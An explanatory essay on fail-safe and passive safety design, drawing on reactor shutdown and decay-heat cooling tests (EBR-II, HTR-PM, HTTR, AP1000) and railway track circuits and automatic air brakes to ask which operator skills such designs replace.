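# Passive safety and fail-safe states as substitutes for operator competence

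## What do fail-safe and passive safety mean, and which skills can they replace?

Fail-safe design and passive safety both aim to make a machine safe without anyone having to step in. A fail-safe machine responds to a foreseen failure, such as a power cut, by moving to a condition in which it does no serious harm. Passive safety relies on gravity, natural convection, stored energy or the properties of materials, so it needs no powered machinery or human action. Nuclear reactors, railways and chemical plants use both. They are appealing partly because safety then depends less on the operator being alert, well trained and quick, though how much less varies across the parts of the operator's job.

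A control valve on a steam pipe is a simple example of the idea. The pipe feeds a heat exchanger, a vessel in which steam warms another fluid, and the danger is that this fluid gets too hot. Compressed air pushes on a diaphragm to hold the valve open, while a spring pushes the other way. If the air hose bursts, the pressure drops and the spring shuts the valve, which stops the steam and lets the exchanger cool. No operator has to hear an alarm, find the valve or turn a handwheel. The training text *Valve Actuators* gives the usual name for this arrangement, "air-to-open, spring-to-close".

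If the pipe carries refrigerant instead of steam, a closed valve would let the fluid heat up, so the spring has to open the valve when the air supply is lost. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guidance appendix to the engineering standards of Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in the United States, uses both cases. It advises designers to work out the "safe direction" of a process and match the controls' response to it. The spring spares the operator from deciding whether to open or close the valve only because a designer has already decided, correctly or not.

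### The basic terms

Every piece of equipment has a default action, which is what it does when it receives no command. The trade magazine Control Global lists four possibilities for a valve that loses its air or power: close fully, open fully, stay in the last position, or keep regulating the flow. An electric valve typically stays where it was when the current failed, according to the textbook page *Valve Failure Modes*. *Valve Actuators* explains that a spring returns a valve with a single solenoid (an electromagnet that moves the valve) to one end, while a valve with two solenoids usually stays where it is.

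A system is in a safe state if people can leave it alone for a stated time without it causing serious harm. For the steam valve, that means the valve is shut and the exchanger is cooling. The standard for reactors is stricter. The 2022 nuclear safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, defines a reactor's safe state as one in which it can no longer sustain its chain reaction and basic functions such as cooling will stay stable for a long time. The glossary uses "controlled state" for a plant that is stable only long enough for its staff to bring it to a safe state.

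A device is fail-safe if a foreseen failure moves it to its safe state. An electric valve that stops half open on the steam pipe has a default action, but it is not fail-safe. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (IAEA, 1991) uses a stricter definition, in which the failure must lead directly to a safe state. If one pump stops and a second takes over, the plant may be safe, but the first pump was not fail-safe. The term also means little unless the failure is named. A steam valve that closes when its hose bursts is fail-safe against that failure, but not against rust that keeps it from closing. The LANL standard explicitly covers loss of power, air supply or control signal, and excludes faults inside the instruments.

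Fail-operational design keeps a system working after a failure when stopping would itself be dangerous, as it would for an aircraft in flight. This requires some kind of reserve. For air-operated equipment that must work during a reactor accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes tanks or cylinders of compressed air or nitrogen that take over from the normal supply.

Active safety systems need an external input when they are used, such as electricity, a signal or a push, while passive systems don't. A motor-driven pump that forces water through a hot reactor is active, while water that circulates because the warm part rises and the cool part sinks is passive. The specialists behind the 1991 definitions considered using "no moving parts" as the criterion instead, but found exceptions. They accepted rupture discs, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure. Some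 objected to check valves, which are one-way valves that the flow itself opens, mainly because they doubted that these were reliable enough. The group decided to treat reliability separately and settled on "no external inputs". The 2022 glossary partly returns to the other criterion, stating that a passive component "has no moving part" but noting that check valves and rupture discs need special consideration. The 1991 criterion is more useful for identifying what a safeguard depends on.

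Inherent safety means that a hazard has been removed altogether. The IAEA's example is a plant that contains no combustible material, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else goes wrong. A passive device, by contrast, can still crack, jam or be sabotaged. The IAEA drew its wording partly from Trevor Kletz, a British writer on safety in the chemical industry, but a 1961 safety evaluation had already described a pressurized water reactor in such terms. A reactor can be called inherently safe only against particular hazards. To make a whole reactor inherently safe, a designer would have to eliminate the radioactive products of fission and the heat they keep giving off, the potential for power surges, and the energy in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. The IAEA judged this apparently impossible at practical sizes and advised against applying the phrase to an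 entire plant. It also applied a "sanity test", which required that no definition should have allowed anyone to describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

Coping time is how long a system stays safe with no human action and no outside supply. Suppose that a tank holds 1,000 tonnes of water, already at boiling point, and has to absorb a steady 10 megawatts of heat. Boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so

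coping time = (1,000,000 kg × 2.26 MJ/kg) ÷ 10 MW = 226,000 seconds, or about 63 hours.

The nearest term to coping time in nuclear practice is the grace period, during which a safety function needs no action by personnel. The IAEA's glossary puts typical grace periods between 20 minutes and 12 hours. A plant can achieve its grace period with automatic equipment, and if that equipment runs on outside electricity, the coping time is shorter than the grace period.

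### Four degrees of passivity

The IAEA reasoned that a device needs three things to move from normal operation to its safe state: some "intelligence" to start the change, such as a signal or a shift in temperature or pressure; a force to drive it; and the means to continue in the new state. A fully passive device supplies all three by itself. Many devices supply only some of them, so the 1991 report sets out four categories.

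| Category | Excludes | Allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside signals, outside power or forces, moving parts, moving fluids | Solid barriers; heat flow by conduction and radiation | The metal cladding around nuclear fuel; a building hardened against earthquakes |
| B | Outside signals, outside power or forces, moving parts | Fluids that move because of heat or pressure differences | Water that circulates naturally through a heat exchanger in a pool |
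| C | Outside signals, outside power or forces | Moving parts, driven by the process itself or by imbalances within the system | Check valves; spring-loaded relief valves; tanks that inject water under stored pressure |
| D | Continuously generated power; starting by hand | An outside signal; energy from batteries, compressed gas or raised water | Control rods that drop when a trip signal releases them |

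None of the four categories prohibits stored energy as such. Category D requires it, and allows the valves that start the system to move only once, powered by stored energy.

In many reactor designs, gravity alone pulls in the control rods, which shut the reactor down by absorbing neutrons. But sensors first have to detect the problem, and a logic circuit has to release the rods. Because this "intelligence" comes from outside the system, the IAEA lists gravity-driven rods under D ("passive execution/active initiation") rather than in a more passive category.

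The steam valve's fail-safe response to loss of air does not protect against overheating from another cause. If the air supply fails, the spring acts without any signal. If the exchanger overheats while the air supply is working, something has to measure the temperature and vent the air before the spring can act, so in that case the valve is a category D device at best.

A low category does not mean that a system is worse. The IAEA report states that passive systems are not necessarily reliable, and that active equipment with variable controls can be more precise, which may matter a good deal during an accident.

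### The five stages of a stop

To assess which operator skills can be replaced, it helps to divide a stop into five stages: noticing the danger, deciding to stop, carrying out the stop, holding the safe state, and restarting. The IAEA's "intelligence" covers the first two, which are worth separating because a person can notice a danger and still not act on it. The IAEA's driving force belongs to the third stage, and its means of carrying on belongs to the fourth. Its list does not include restarting.

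To notice a problem, an operator has to be watching the right instrument and know what a normal reading looks like. Sensors can take this over, but a failing signal can hide the danger, as an example in the LANL standard shows. Suppose high temperature is the danger and the transmitter sends a stronger signal as the temperature rises. If the signal fades, the controller treats the weak reading as cold and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm doesn't sound. An extra alarm for low signals detects a sudden loss but not a gradual one. The standard's preferred design is a transmitter that works in reverse, so that a lost signal counts as hot. For gradual loss, it recommends a second alarm circuit wired directly to the sensor.

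Deciding to act takes judgement and authority, because the operator has to weigh a doubtful reading against the cost of lost production and may need some nerve to act on it. A trip, which is an automatic move to the safe state, replaces that judgement with a threshold set in advance. A dead-man device goes further and stops the machine as soon as a person stops acting on it, for example by relaxing their grip. Both can cause spurious trips, which happen without a real hazard. *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), warned that a passive feature which acts at the wrong moment may have major consequences, such as a loss of pressure in a reactor's main cooling circuit. LANL's remedy for spurious trips in process plants is to fit two transmitters and compare each with the lower of the two readings. The designer thus decides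 in advance how to treat a suspect reading. One deviation alarm means that staff have lost the backup, and only both alarms together should call for a shutdown.

Carrying out the stop takes speed, sometimes strength, and knowledge of which valve to turn first. Springs and gravity are most useful at this stage. WENRA is generally cautious about passive systems, but it accepts that they leave less room for human error here, because few components have to change state and the system then runs without an operator.

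Holding the safe state is slower work and calls for diagnosis over hours or days. The forces that drive natural circulation are weak, so it can be disrupted by small disturbances that a pump would overcome. WENRA mentions gas that will not condense, which can collect in a pipe and block the flow, and hot weather for systems that give up their heat to the air. The flow also weakens as the system cools, because the temperature difference that drives it shrinks. The regulators therefore want instruments that show whether a passive system is working, and emergency procedures as thorough as those for active plants. The staff who check on the plant usually need reliable, continuous power for monitoring, lighting and ventilation, even if the plant can cool itself without electricity.

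Restarting requires the deepest knowledge of the plant, because someone has to find out why it stopped and whether the cause is gone. Passive devices offer little help, and a burst rupture disc has to be replaced. Automation can make restarting more dangerous. The LANL standard notes that most digital controllers can resume in several ways when power returns, and that some combinations of settings could cause unexpected and unsafe operation.

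Design and maintenance are not part of this sequence, because people do both long before the danger appears. A designer has to choose the safe direction, set the thresholds and anticipate the failures. A maintenance crew has to keep the hardware in the condition the designer assumed. WENRA's examples of human error in passive systems, such as builders leaving tools inside the equipment, come from this earlier work.

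In the 1980s, some fail-safe equipment at American reactors did not work as intended. Plant accident analyses had assumed that equipment dependent on compressed air would either fail safe when the air failed or finish its job on a backup tank. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-28* (1987) reported failures that contradicted this assumption. At Brunswick 2, in September 1985, several of the valves that isolate the reactor's main steam lines did not close because the air supply was contaminated. *Recently discovered safety system problems resulting from air system deficiencies*, a review, traced most such failures to design or maintenance. In 1988 the NRC wrote to plant owners about the same weaknesses and added that operators were not well trained for a loss of air. It is fair to conclude that the spring or the backup tank had replaced a skill of the control room operators but made the plant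 depend on a different skill among maintenance staff. These reports give no failure rate because they do not count the fail-safe devices that worked as intended over the same years.

### The limits on "no operator action needed"

A claim that a system needs no operator action is therefore incomplete without the length of time and the failures it covers. The 63-hour figure for the water tank applies only if the tank starts full, the heat stays at 10 megawatts and no pipe breaks. If a crack has already drained half the water, about 31 hours remain. The IAEA likewise requires anyone calculating a grace period to first define the accidents they are considering and set a limit on the radiation dose outside the plant during that period.

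The list of failures must also include how each failure happens. Specifications for the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi required certain valves to move to a set position on loss of air, but did not state how fast the air would be lost. Each valve had an actuator, made by Hiller, with its own tank of stored air. Smaller valves, controlled by the plant's air supply, directed the stored air into the actuator's cylinder. This worked when the plant's air was lost suddenly, but NRC's *Information Notice No. 82-25* (1982) explains that during a slow loss the smaller valves let the stored air escape to the atmosphere, leaving none to drive the actuator. The remedies proposed in NRC's *Issue 43 reliability air systems* included tests in which staff would lower the air pressure gradually, as well as regular checks of the backup tanks and air quality.

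For much the same reason, the IAEA report discourages the phrase "walkaway safe", which some people in the industry had used for reactors with long grace periods. The public could easily have thought it meant that staff could leave after an accident, which nobody had intended. The report recommends stating the length of the grace period instead.

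## How does a nuclear reactor shut down and stay cool when nobody acts?

After a fault, a nuclear plant has to stop the chain reaction in its fuel, which takes seconds, and then keep the fuel cool, which can take weeks or months. The fuel still needs cooling because the radioactive fragments of split atoms in it continue to give off heat, called decay heat, that nobody can switch off. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 all shut down when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted after they lost cooling. To keep a reactor safe without operators, designers have to provide for both tasks, and they use different physics for each.

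### Ending the chain reaction

A reactor runs at steady power when the neutrons from each fission, or splitting of an atom, cause on average exactly one more fission. Control rods absorb neutrons. When enough of them are in the core, each round of fissions is smaller than the one before and the chain reaction dies out. Engineers call the rapid insertion of all the rods a scram.

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, the control rods hang above the core on long shafts. Latches grip each shaft only while current flows through electromagnetic coils. Sensors measure the neutron level and the pressure, temperature and flow of the coolant, and logic circuits compare the readings with preset limits. The circuits typically trigger a scram when two out of four sensors show that a limit has been crossed. Circuit breakers then cut the current to the coils, the latches release, and the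 rods fall into the core within a few seconds.

A power cut also makes the rods drop, without sensors or logic, so they are fail-safe against loss of power, much as the spring-loaded steam valve was against loss of air. But if the coolant overheats while the power is on, the rods stay up until the breakers open. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the breakers failed to open on an automatic signal.

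Boiling-water reactors cannot use gravity in this way because the equipment that separates and dries the steam takes up the space above the core, so the rods enter from below. Each rod sits on a piston, and compressed nitrogen keeps a nearby tank of water under pressure. In normal operation, compressed air holds a set of valves shut, and energized solenoids keep the air from escaping. When a trip signal or a power cut turns the solenoids off, the air escapes, which lets springs open the valves. The stored pressure then drives the piston and rod upwards, and a latch stops the rod from sliding back.

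The default action is the same as in a pressurized water reactor, but it depends on more hardware. The tank must still be at pressure, and the water above the piston must have an empty space to flow into. The IAEA's *Passive Safety Systems and Natural Circulation in Water Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2009) puts rods driven by stored pressure in category D, along with rods driven by gravity.

A reactor's power can also fall without the control rods moving if the reactor has negative temperature feedback, meaning that extra heat makes the chain reaction harder to sustain. Hot uranium captures more neutrons without splitting, which physicists call the Doppler effect. Fuel, steel and coolant also expand as they warm, and in a small sodium-cooled core this lets more neutrons escape. Designers have to choose the fuel and layout so that the total effect is negative. At Chernobyl, boiling in the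 core increased the power instead.

Temperature feedback needs no signal, breaker or stored pressure, but it does not keep a reactor shut down by itself. If the core cools to its original temperature, the effect reverses and the power can return, so the control rods still have to go in eventually.

### The heat that remains

The water tank in the earlier coping-time example absorbed a steady 10 megawatts. Real decay heat starts much higher and falls, quickly at first and then very slowly. After a single burst of fissions, the heat from the fragments declines roughly as time to the power −1.2. A reactor that has run for T seconds amounts to a long series of such bursts. Adding up their contributions, which means integrating from t to t + T, gives a common approximation:

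P/P0 = 0.066 [t^-0.2 − (t + T)^-0.2]

P0 is the power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. If the reactor ran for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t^-0.2 is 0.194 and the other term is 0.032, so the decay heat is 0.066 × 0.162, or about 1.1% of full power. The table applies the formula to a reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat, a typical size for a large plant.

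| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.0% | 119 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 3 days | 0.3% | 10 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW |

Designers use more detailed data, but the approximation shows the scale of the cooling needed. The decay heat would boil away about 735 tonnes of water in the first day and about 1,630 tonnes in the first three days, if the water were already at boiling point. The heat falls quickly in the first few hours and much more slowly afterwards. It takes roughly another week to halve from its level at one day, so the plant still needs cooling long after the first day.

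### Cooling without pumps

Natural circulation, in which warm coolant rises and cool coolant sinks without a pump, needs a reactor at the bottom of a loop and a heat exchanger higher up. The push behind it, expressed as the height of a column of the coolant, is

driving head = height difference × (density difference ÷ density).

Argonne National Laboratory's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small sodium-cooled power plant in Idaho, gives an idea of the size of this push. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) gives the height of its heat exchanger above the reactor inlet as about 18 feet (5.5 metres). *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR--II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues) gives the sodium's normal temperature as 371°C at the inlet and 473°C at the outlet. Over that range sodium loses just under 3%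 of its density, so the driving head comes to about 15 centimetres. The pumps delivered a head of 200 feet (61 metres), about 400 times as much.

Such a weak push can be enough because, a few seconds after a scram, the reactor produces only about a twentieth of its normal heat. Flow in a pipe varies roughly with the square root of the pressure driving it, so a four-hundredth of the normal pressure could still move about a twentieth of the normal flow.

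Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurized water reactor, relies on gravity, stored gas pressure and natural circulation for emergency cooling. If the plant loses power but its pipes are intact, valves open a loop between the reactor and a heat exchanger in a large tank of water inside the containment, the sealed steel vessel around the reactor. Hot water rises to the heat exchanger, gives up its heat to the tank and sinks back to the core. The IAEA puts such loops in category D because a valve has to open before the water can move.

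If a pipe breaks, the reactor also needs new water. Two elevated tanks, connected to the reactor at top and bottom, can feed it while the pressure is still high. Once the pressure drops far enough, nitrogen in another pair of tanks pushes their water through check valves. Other valves then release the remaining pressure so the big tank can drain into the reactor by gravity. Later, water that has collected on the containment floor can flow back into the core and boil there.

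These steps move heat from the core into the steel containment vessel, but the heat still has to get out of the building. Steam condenses on the inside of the vessel and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof flows over the outside and evaporates into air rising through the gap between the vessel and the surrounding concrete. Westinghouse sized the tank to last 72 hours, which is the plant's advertised coping time. Nobody has to start a pump or a diesel generator during that period, but valves must open and batteries must power the instruments.

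After 72 hours, the staff have to refill the roof tank. The AP1000 keeps more water on site, with pumps to lift it and small diesel generators to run the pumps and instruments. The water and fuel should last until about the seventh day, after which someone has to bring in more from elsewhere. The reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power, so the approximation above gives about 11.5 megawatts of decay heat at 72 hours. Removing all of it by evaporation takes up to 18 tonnes of water an hour. A fire pump can easily supply that, and the staff have had three days to prepare. They still have to know which connection to use, whether the pumps work and how much water is left, so the design delays the need for operator skill but doesn't remove it.

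### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

On 3 April 1986, Argonne's staff tested passive shutdown and passive cooling together in two runs at EBR-II. The reactor produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, and its core, pumps and heat exchanger sat in a pool of about 340 cubic metres of sodium. Both tests began at full power, and no control rod moved in either.

In one test, the staff simulated a complete loss of mains electricity. They bypassed the automatic scrams that respond to a loss of flow, then cut the power to the main pumps and to the pump that carried heat away to the steam plant (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987, *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*). The main pumps took about 95 seconds to spin down. Flow fell faster than power, so the sodium in the core heated up, the materials expanded and the chain reaction weakened. Chang and colleagues report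 that the core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds, then dropped well below the peak as the fission power fell towards zero.

Before the test, the team calculated that the hottest fuel cladding could reach 802°C if every uncertainty turned out badly. Their normal limit for such an event was 715°C, so they had to justify a higher one by heating fuel in furnaces and in the reactor. The measured sodium temperatures agreed well with the team's central prediction, which was below 802°C, and the test caused no damage. The margin also depended on how long the fuel stayed hot. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997) describes an earlier experiment in which fuel ran at up to 800°C for about 42 minutes before a pin failed. Temperatures in the April test peaked within two minutes.

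The pumps still helped cool the reactor. A small auxiliary pump kept running on a battery, as it would in a real blackout. The main pumps slowed gradually because new controls kept each one connected to its motor-generator, whose heavy rotating parts stored energy. Planchon and colleagues state that they could not have run the tests with the old controls. In another full-power test, the team switched the auxiliary pump off but made the main pumps take 300 seconds to stop, and the calculated upper bound for the cladding temperature was only 672°C. Safety therefore depends partly on how slowly the pumps stop, and somebody has to design and maintain the equipment that controls this.

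The other test on 3 April removed the reactor's normal means of getting rid of heat. The main pumps kept running, but the staff stopped the flow of sodium to the steam plant and prevented the emergency coolers from opening. The pool warmed, so the sodium entering the core became hotter, and the power fell. The core outlet temperature never rose above its starting value. The normal scrams were still in service, but conditions never triggered them.

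Simple arithmetic predicts where this test should settle. Engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, in units called dollars. EBR-II gained about 0.30 dollars as it went from full power to zero, and lost 0.004 dollars for each degree Fahrenheit that the incoming sodium warmed, or about 0.0072 per degree Celsius. The two effects cancel at

0.30 ÷ 0.0072 = about 42°C above the starting temperature.

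Chang and colleagues give an observed value of 45°C. Planchon and colleagues give the Celsius coefficient as 0.0022, which doesn't match their Fahrenheit figure and looks like a conversion error.

EBR-II's sodium pool could also absorb decay heat for a long time without being cooled. Given sodium's standard properties, the pool's 340 cubic metres would absorb about 370 megajoules for each degree Celsius of warming. A day of decay heat from the 62.5 megawatt core would therefore warm the pool by only about 90°C, even if no heat escaped.

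No operator had to act during either test, but the staff did a great deal of skilled work beforehand. The blackout test was the last of 19 loss-of-flow tests without a scram. The staff began the series at a sixth of full power and compared measurements with predictions after each test. For the blackout test, they added a special scram triggered by high core temperatures and a computer circuit that would drop a rod if a pump slowed too fast. They also cut power to the motors that move the control rods, because their analysis showed that accidentally withdrawing a rod could overpower the feedback and overheat the fuel. The tests are strong evidence about a loss of cooling in that reactor, but they don't address accidental rod withdrawal.

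### The HTR-PM tests of 2023

EBR-II was small, and heat escapes less easily from a large core. China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, offered a test of passive cooling at commercial scale. Its two reactors share one turbine and are cooled by helium. Their fuel is in graphite balls 60 millimetres across, each holding thousands of coated uranium particles. The reactors produce about 3.2 megawatts of heat per cubic metre of core, roughly a thirtieth of that of a pressurized water reactor, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. Decay heat can therefore pass through the graphite and the vessel wall to a cooling system outside, by conduction, radiation and natural circulation.

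Engineers led by Tsinghua University tested one reactor on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September (IFLScience, *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor*). While each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, they cut the power to its helium blower and feedwater pump, then monitored temperatures for 50 hours. Temperatures peaked early at around 900°C, below the fuel particles' limit of 1,620°C (Duckett, *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*), and stabilized within 36 hours (NucNet).

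The tests began at 80% of capacity, based on the 250 megawatts per reactor given in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an analysis by GRS, a German nuclear safety institute. Decay heat is proportional to power, so a test from full capacity would have had a quarter more heat to remove. The loss of cooling also triggered a scram that inserted the rods, so the tests demonstrated only passive removal of decay heat, whereas EBR-II had also demonstrated passive shutdown. The 900°C peak can't be compared directly with the 1,620°C limit, because the engineers were monitoring reactor components and the limit applies to the particles inside the balls.

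The staff also controlled the helium pressure throughout to protect the equipment. GRS relies on calculations to conclude that passive cooling would still be enough if the helium escaped in an accident. Tests at Germany's much smaller AVR reactor, which simulated a loss of coolant with no emergency cooling, provide some experimental support (Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues, 1991).

The Chinese team called its result "inherent safety". GRS follows the IAEA's advice not to apply that label to a whole reactor, and says instead that this one has inherently safe characteristics. Air or steam entering the core could corrode the hot graphite, and steam would also increase the reactivity. Designers have dealt with these hazards by other means, such as placing the steam generator lower than the core and providing a way to isolate it. Low power density also makes the plant's electricity more expensive.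 The researchers put its cost about 20% above that of electricity from China's commercial pressurized water reactors.

Japan has since tested what the Chinese trials left out. On 27 March 2024, operators of the HTTR, a helium-cooled research reactor, stopped all the gas circulators at its full power of 30 megawatts and did not activate the shutdown system. The power fell to about zero and the reactor became stable, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Results of safety demonstration tests*. In a 2022 test the operators had also switched off the cooling around the vessel, but at only 30% power, so the harshest combination, full power with both kinds of cooling off, remains untested there. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, July 2025) is the agency's report on the full-power test. The project has been extended to March 2027 so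 that modellers can compare their computer codes with one of the tests, according to NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*.

### Why weak forces are hard to predict

That comparison is needed because the forces involved are small. With a driving head of 15 centimetres, minor variations in temperature and friction can determine how much coolant flows, and sometimes in which direction.

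The EBR-II test SHRT-17 shows the difficulty. The staff scrammed the reactor from full power and cut the electricity to every coolant pump, including the auxiliary one. The chain reaction stopped almost at once while the main pumps were still turning, so barely warmed sodium filled the pipe leading up to the heat exchanger and removed much of the lift that drives natural circulation. The pumps stopped after about 50 seconds, decay heat warmed the sodium in the core again, and cooler sodium spilled into the downward side of the heat exchanger. The circulation then recovered and the core temperature passed its peak. The core was hottest during the change from pumped flow to natural circulation, and the outcome depended on pump inertia, the layout of the pipes and how quickly other parts of the plant cooled.

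The Argonne team predicted the core temperatures in this test very well, but they had years of measurements from the same plant, and outsiders found the task harder. *EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (Briggs, Hu and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in which groups from eleven countries simulated SHRT-17 and the April 1986 blackout test before seeing the results. Seven of the twelve groups that attempted SHRT-17 predicted the temperature in one of the inlet chambers to within one degree throughout, but most predicted too much flow through a main pump once it had spun down. This error is on the dangerous side because the real coolant was moving more slowly than predicted.

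One cause was the state of the stopped pumps' rotors. A locked rotor obstructs the flow differently from one that the coolant can still turn. The analysts concluded from the flow data that both pumps had locked in SHRT-17 and that neither had in the blackout test, contrary to what they had first thought. Many models also left out the layers of warmer and cooler sodium in the pool, or treated two slightly different pumps as one. Most groups improved their models after seeing the data and came much closer to the measurements, but a fit to known results is weaker evidence than a correct forecast. The measurements were also less certain at low flow, and one of the two pump flowmeters no longer worked.

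Water-cooled designs have similar problems. The IAEA notes that when two kinds of emergency tank share a pipe, flow from one can noticeably affect flow from the other. With some pipe layouts, water meant for the core could go towards a steam generator instead. Steam from an uncovered core can hold back water draining in by gravity. Analysts also have to track the boron dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons, because it may not mix evenly. This issue later complicated the licensing of the NuScale reactor.

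### Estimating reliability, and the designers' reply

Engineers can count how often a valve or breaker has failed to work on demand. Natural circulation is harder to assess because it can be too weak even when every part is intact. Analysts usually estimate the two kinds of failure separately. For the flow, they give each uncertain quantity, such as friction, heat transfer, trapped gas or outside temperature, a range of likely values. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and simulates the accident for each. The share of runs in which the fuel gets too hot is the estimated chance that the flow fails, which analysts combine with the chance that a valve does not open. The estimate is only as good as the simulation and the chosen ranges, so the errors in the EBR-II exercise matter.

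Full-scale tests cannot replace this calculation. If a system has a chance p of failing each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this equal to 0.05. HTR-PM's two successful tests are, on their own, compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row. Confidence in HTR-PM's cooling comes from well-understood physics and large temperature margins, and the tests check that the models of these are roughly right under the test conditions.

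Designers reply that there are reasons to doubt active systems too. Planchon and colleagues (1985) compare what makes active and passive protection reliable. Active protection relies on several separate sets of equipment of different types, so that one fault cannot disable them all. As the required reliability rises, the plant needs more of this equipment and becomes difficult to build and cumbersome to maintain. Passive protection relies on the quality of the design, the test data behind it and the construction. This is a fair argument, but it also means that passive safety depends more on the competence of analysts and builders and less on that of operators in an emergency.

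According to Sackett, the simplification meant that EBR-II needed no emergency electricity to protect its core, and that its safety case did not require any pump or valve to meet the strict nuclear standard for safety equipment. He also argues that cooling by air flowing around the vessel is practical for sodium reactors of up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, and that larger ones could use coolers immersed in the pool. Sackett and the other Argonne researchers were assessing their own reactor, but the 1986 measurements support the central claim about loss of cooling. How far that claim applies to other reactors depends on their fuel. EBR-II's metal fuel conducts heat well and stays relatively cool, whereas Planchon and colleagues expected a much less favourable response from the uranium oxide that most power reactors use.

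Before the full-power trials, the Argonne staff changed the coolant flow by up to 30% in either direction and measured how the power responded. These small tests, and similar ones for the inlet temperature, predicted well what happened when the pumps stopped. Operators of a new plant could repeat them without endangering the fuel, to check both the original design and the feedback of that particular core.

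Chang and colleagues wanted to go further and let feedback control the reactor during normal operation, so that the control rods could be weaker and accidentally withdrawing one would be less dangerous. The worst failure of the new controls they found began at low power, with far too much sodium flowing to the steam plant, and could overheat the reactor if a protective trip also failed. They considered this very unlikely and said it would develop slowly enough for an operator to intervene.

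## How does a railway stop a train when a wire, a brake pipe or a driver fails?

A stopped train is usually safe where it is, as long as other trains keep away from it, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Railways can therefore respond to very different failures by stopping the train. A broken signal wire turns the signal red, a burst brake pipe applies the brakes, and the train stops if the driver lets go of the controls. Driver failure is the hardest to deal with, because simple cab equipment can't detect whether a person is paying attention, only something cruder, such as the weight of a foot on a pedal.

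### The track circuit

Signalling engineers divide a line into sections called blocks and try to allow only one train into each block at a time. On many railways, a closed track circuit detects whether a block is empty. Insulated joints separate the block's rails from those on either side. A low-voltage supply, such as a battery, feeds current into one rail at one end of the block. The current flows along that rail to the far end, through the coil of a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet), and back along the other rail. The electromagnet lifts a hinged piece of iron called the armature, which closes the contacts that let the signal show green.

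When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current a much easier path than the coil. The magnet weakens and the armature drops under its own weight, which breaks the circuit for the green lamp and completes the one for the red lamp. A dead battery or a broken wire has the same effect, and so does a broken rail if the gap interrupts the current. The green lamp therefore stays lit only while enough current reaches the coil, and designers could also give AI systems permissions that lapse unless they are continuously maintained.

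If the signal loses all its power, the red lamp goes out too. Railway rules generally require drivers to treat a dark signal as red, so safety then depends on the driver noticing the unlit signal.

A relay stuck in the raised position could show green for an occupied block, so manufacturers design signalling relays to prevent this. The armature is heavy enough to fall reliably, sometimes with help from a spring. Small non-magnetic stops keep it from touching the magnet's core, where leftover magnetism might hold it. Many relays pair a metal contact with a carbon one, because two metal contacts could weld together. A sealed case keeps out dirt. The installer has to mount a gravity relay upright, or the armature won't fall.

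The train also has to make good electrical contact with the rails. Suppose a 1.5-volt supply feeds the rails through a 2-ohm resistor, and the relay coil has a resistance of 4 ohms. In an empty block, the coil receives 1.5 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.25 amps. A train with a resistance of 0.06 ohms from rail to rail cuts this to about 0.01 amps, and the armature drops. If rust raises the train's resistance to 2 ohms, the coil still receives 0.15 amps. That may keep the armature up, because a relay needs less current to stay closed than to close.

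### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Railway engineers call a failure that leaves equipment in a safe condition a right-side failure. For example, a dead track circuit battery turns the signal red even when no train is there. A wrong-side failure leaves equipment less safe than it should be, such as when a signal shows green for an occupied block. It can be caused by poor contact between a train's wheels and rusty rails, a faulty track circuit that misses a stationary train, as at Fort Totten in Washington in 2009, or a stray wire that feeds current to a relay, as at Clapham Junction in London in 1988.

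Double switching is one defence against stray wires. Engineers put contacts in both the positive and the negative wire to a relay, so a single false connection can't energize it. If each false connection had a one in 10,000 chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in 100 million. But a technician who wires one side badly may well do the same on the other, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Double switching also needs more relays and contacts, and railways use it selectively.

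### The automatic brake

In the simplest air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on. If a hose burst or a coupling broke, the cars behind it had no brakes. George Westinghouse patented a safer version in 1872, in which air pressure holds the brakes off.

A compressor on the locomotive pumps air into a pipe that runs the length of the train, and each car has its own reservoir of air. A valve on each car responds to the difference in pressure between the pipe and the reservoir. While the pipe pressure is high, the valve fills the reservoir and keeps the brake cylinder empty. When the pipe pressure drops, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the cylinder, and a piston applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If the train comes apart, the hoses separate, the pipe empties and both parts brake, even if no one has noticed.

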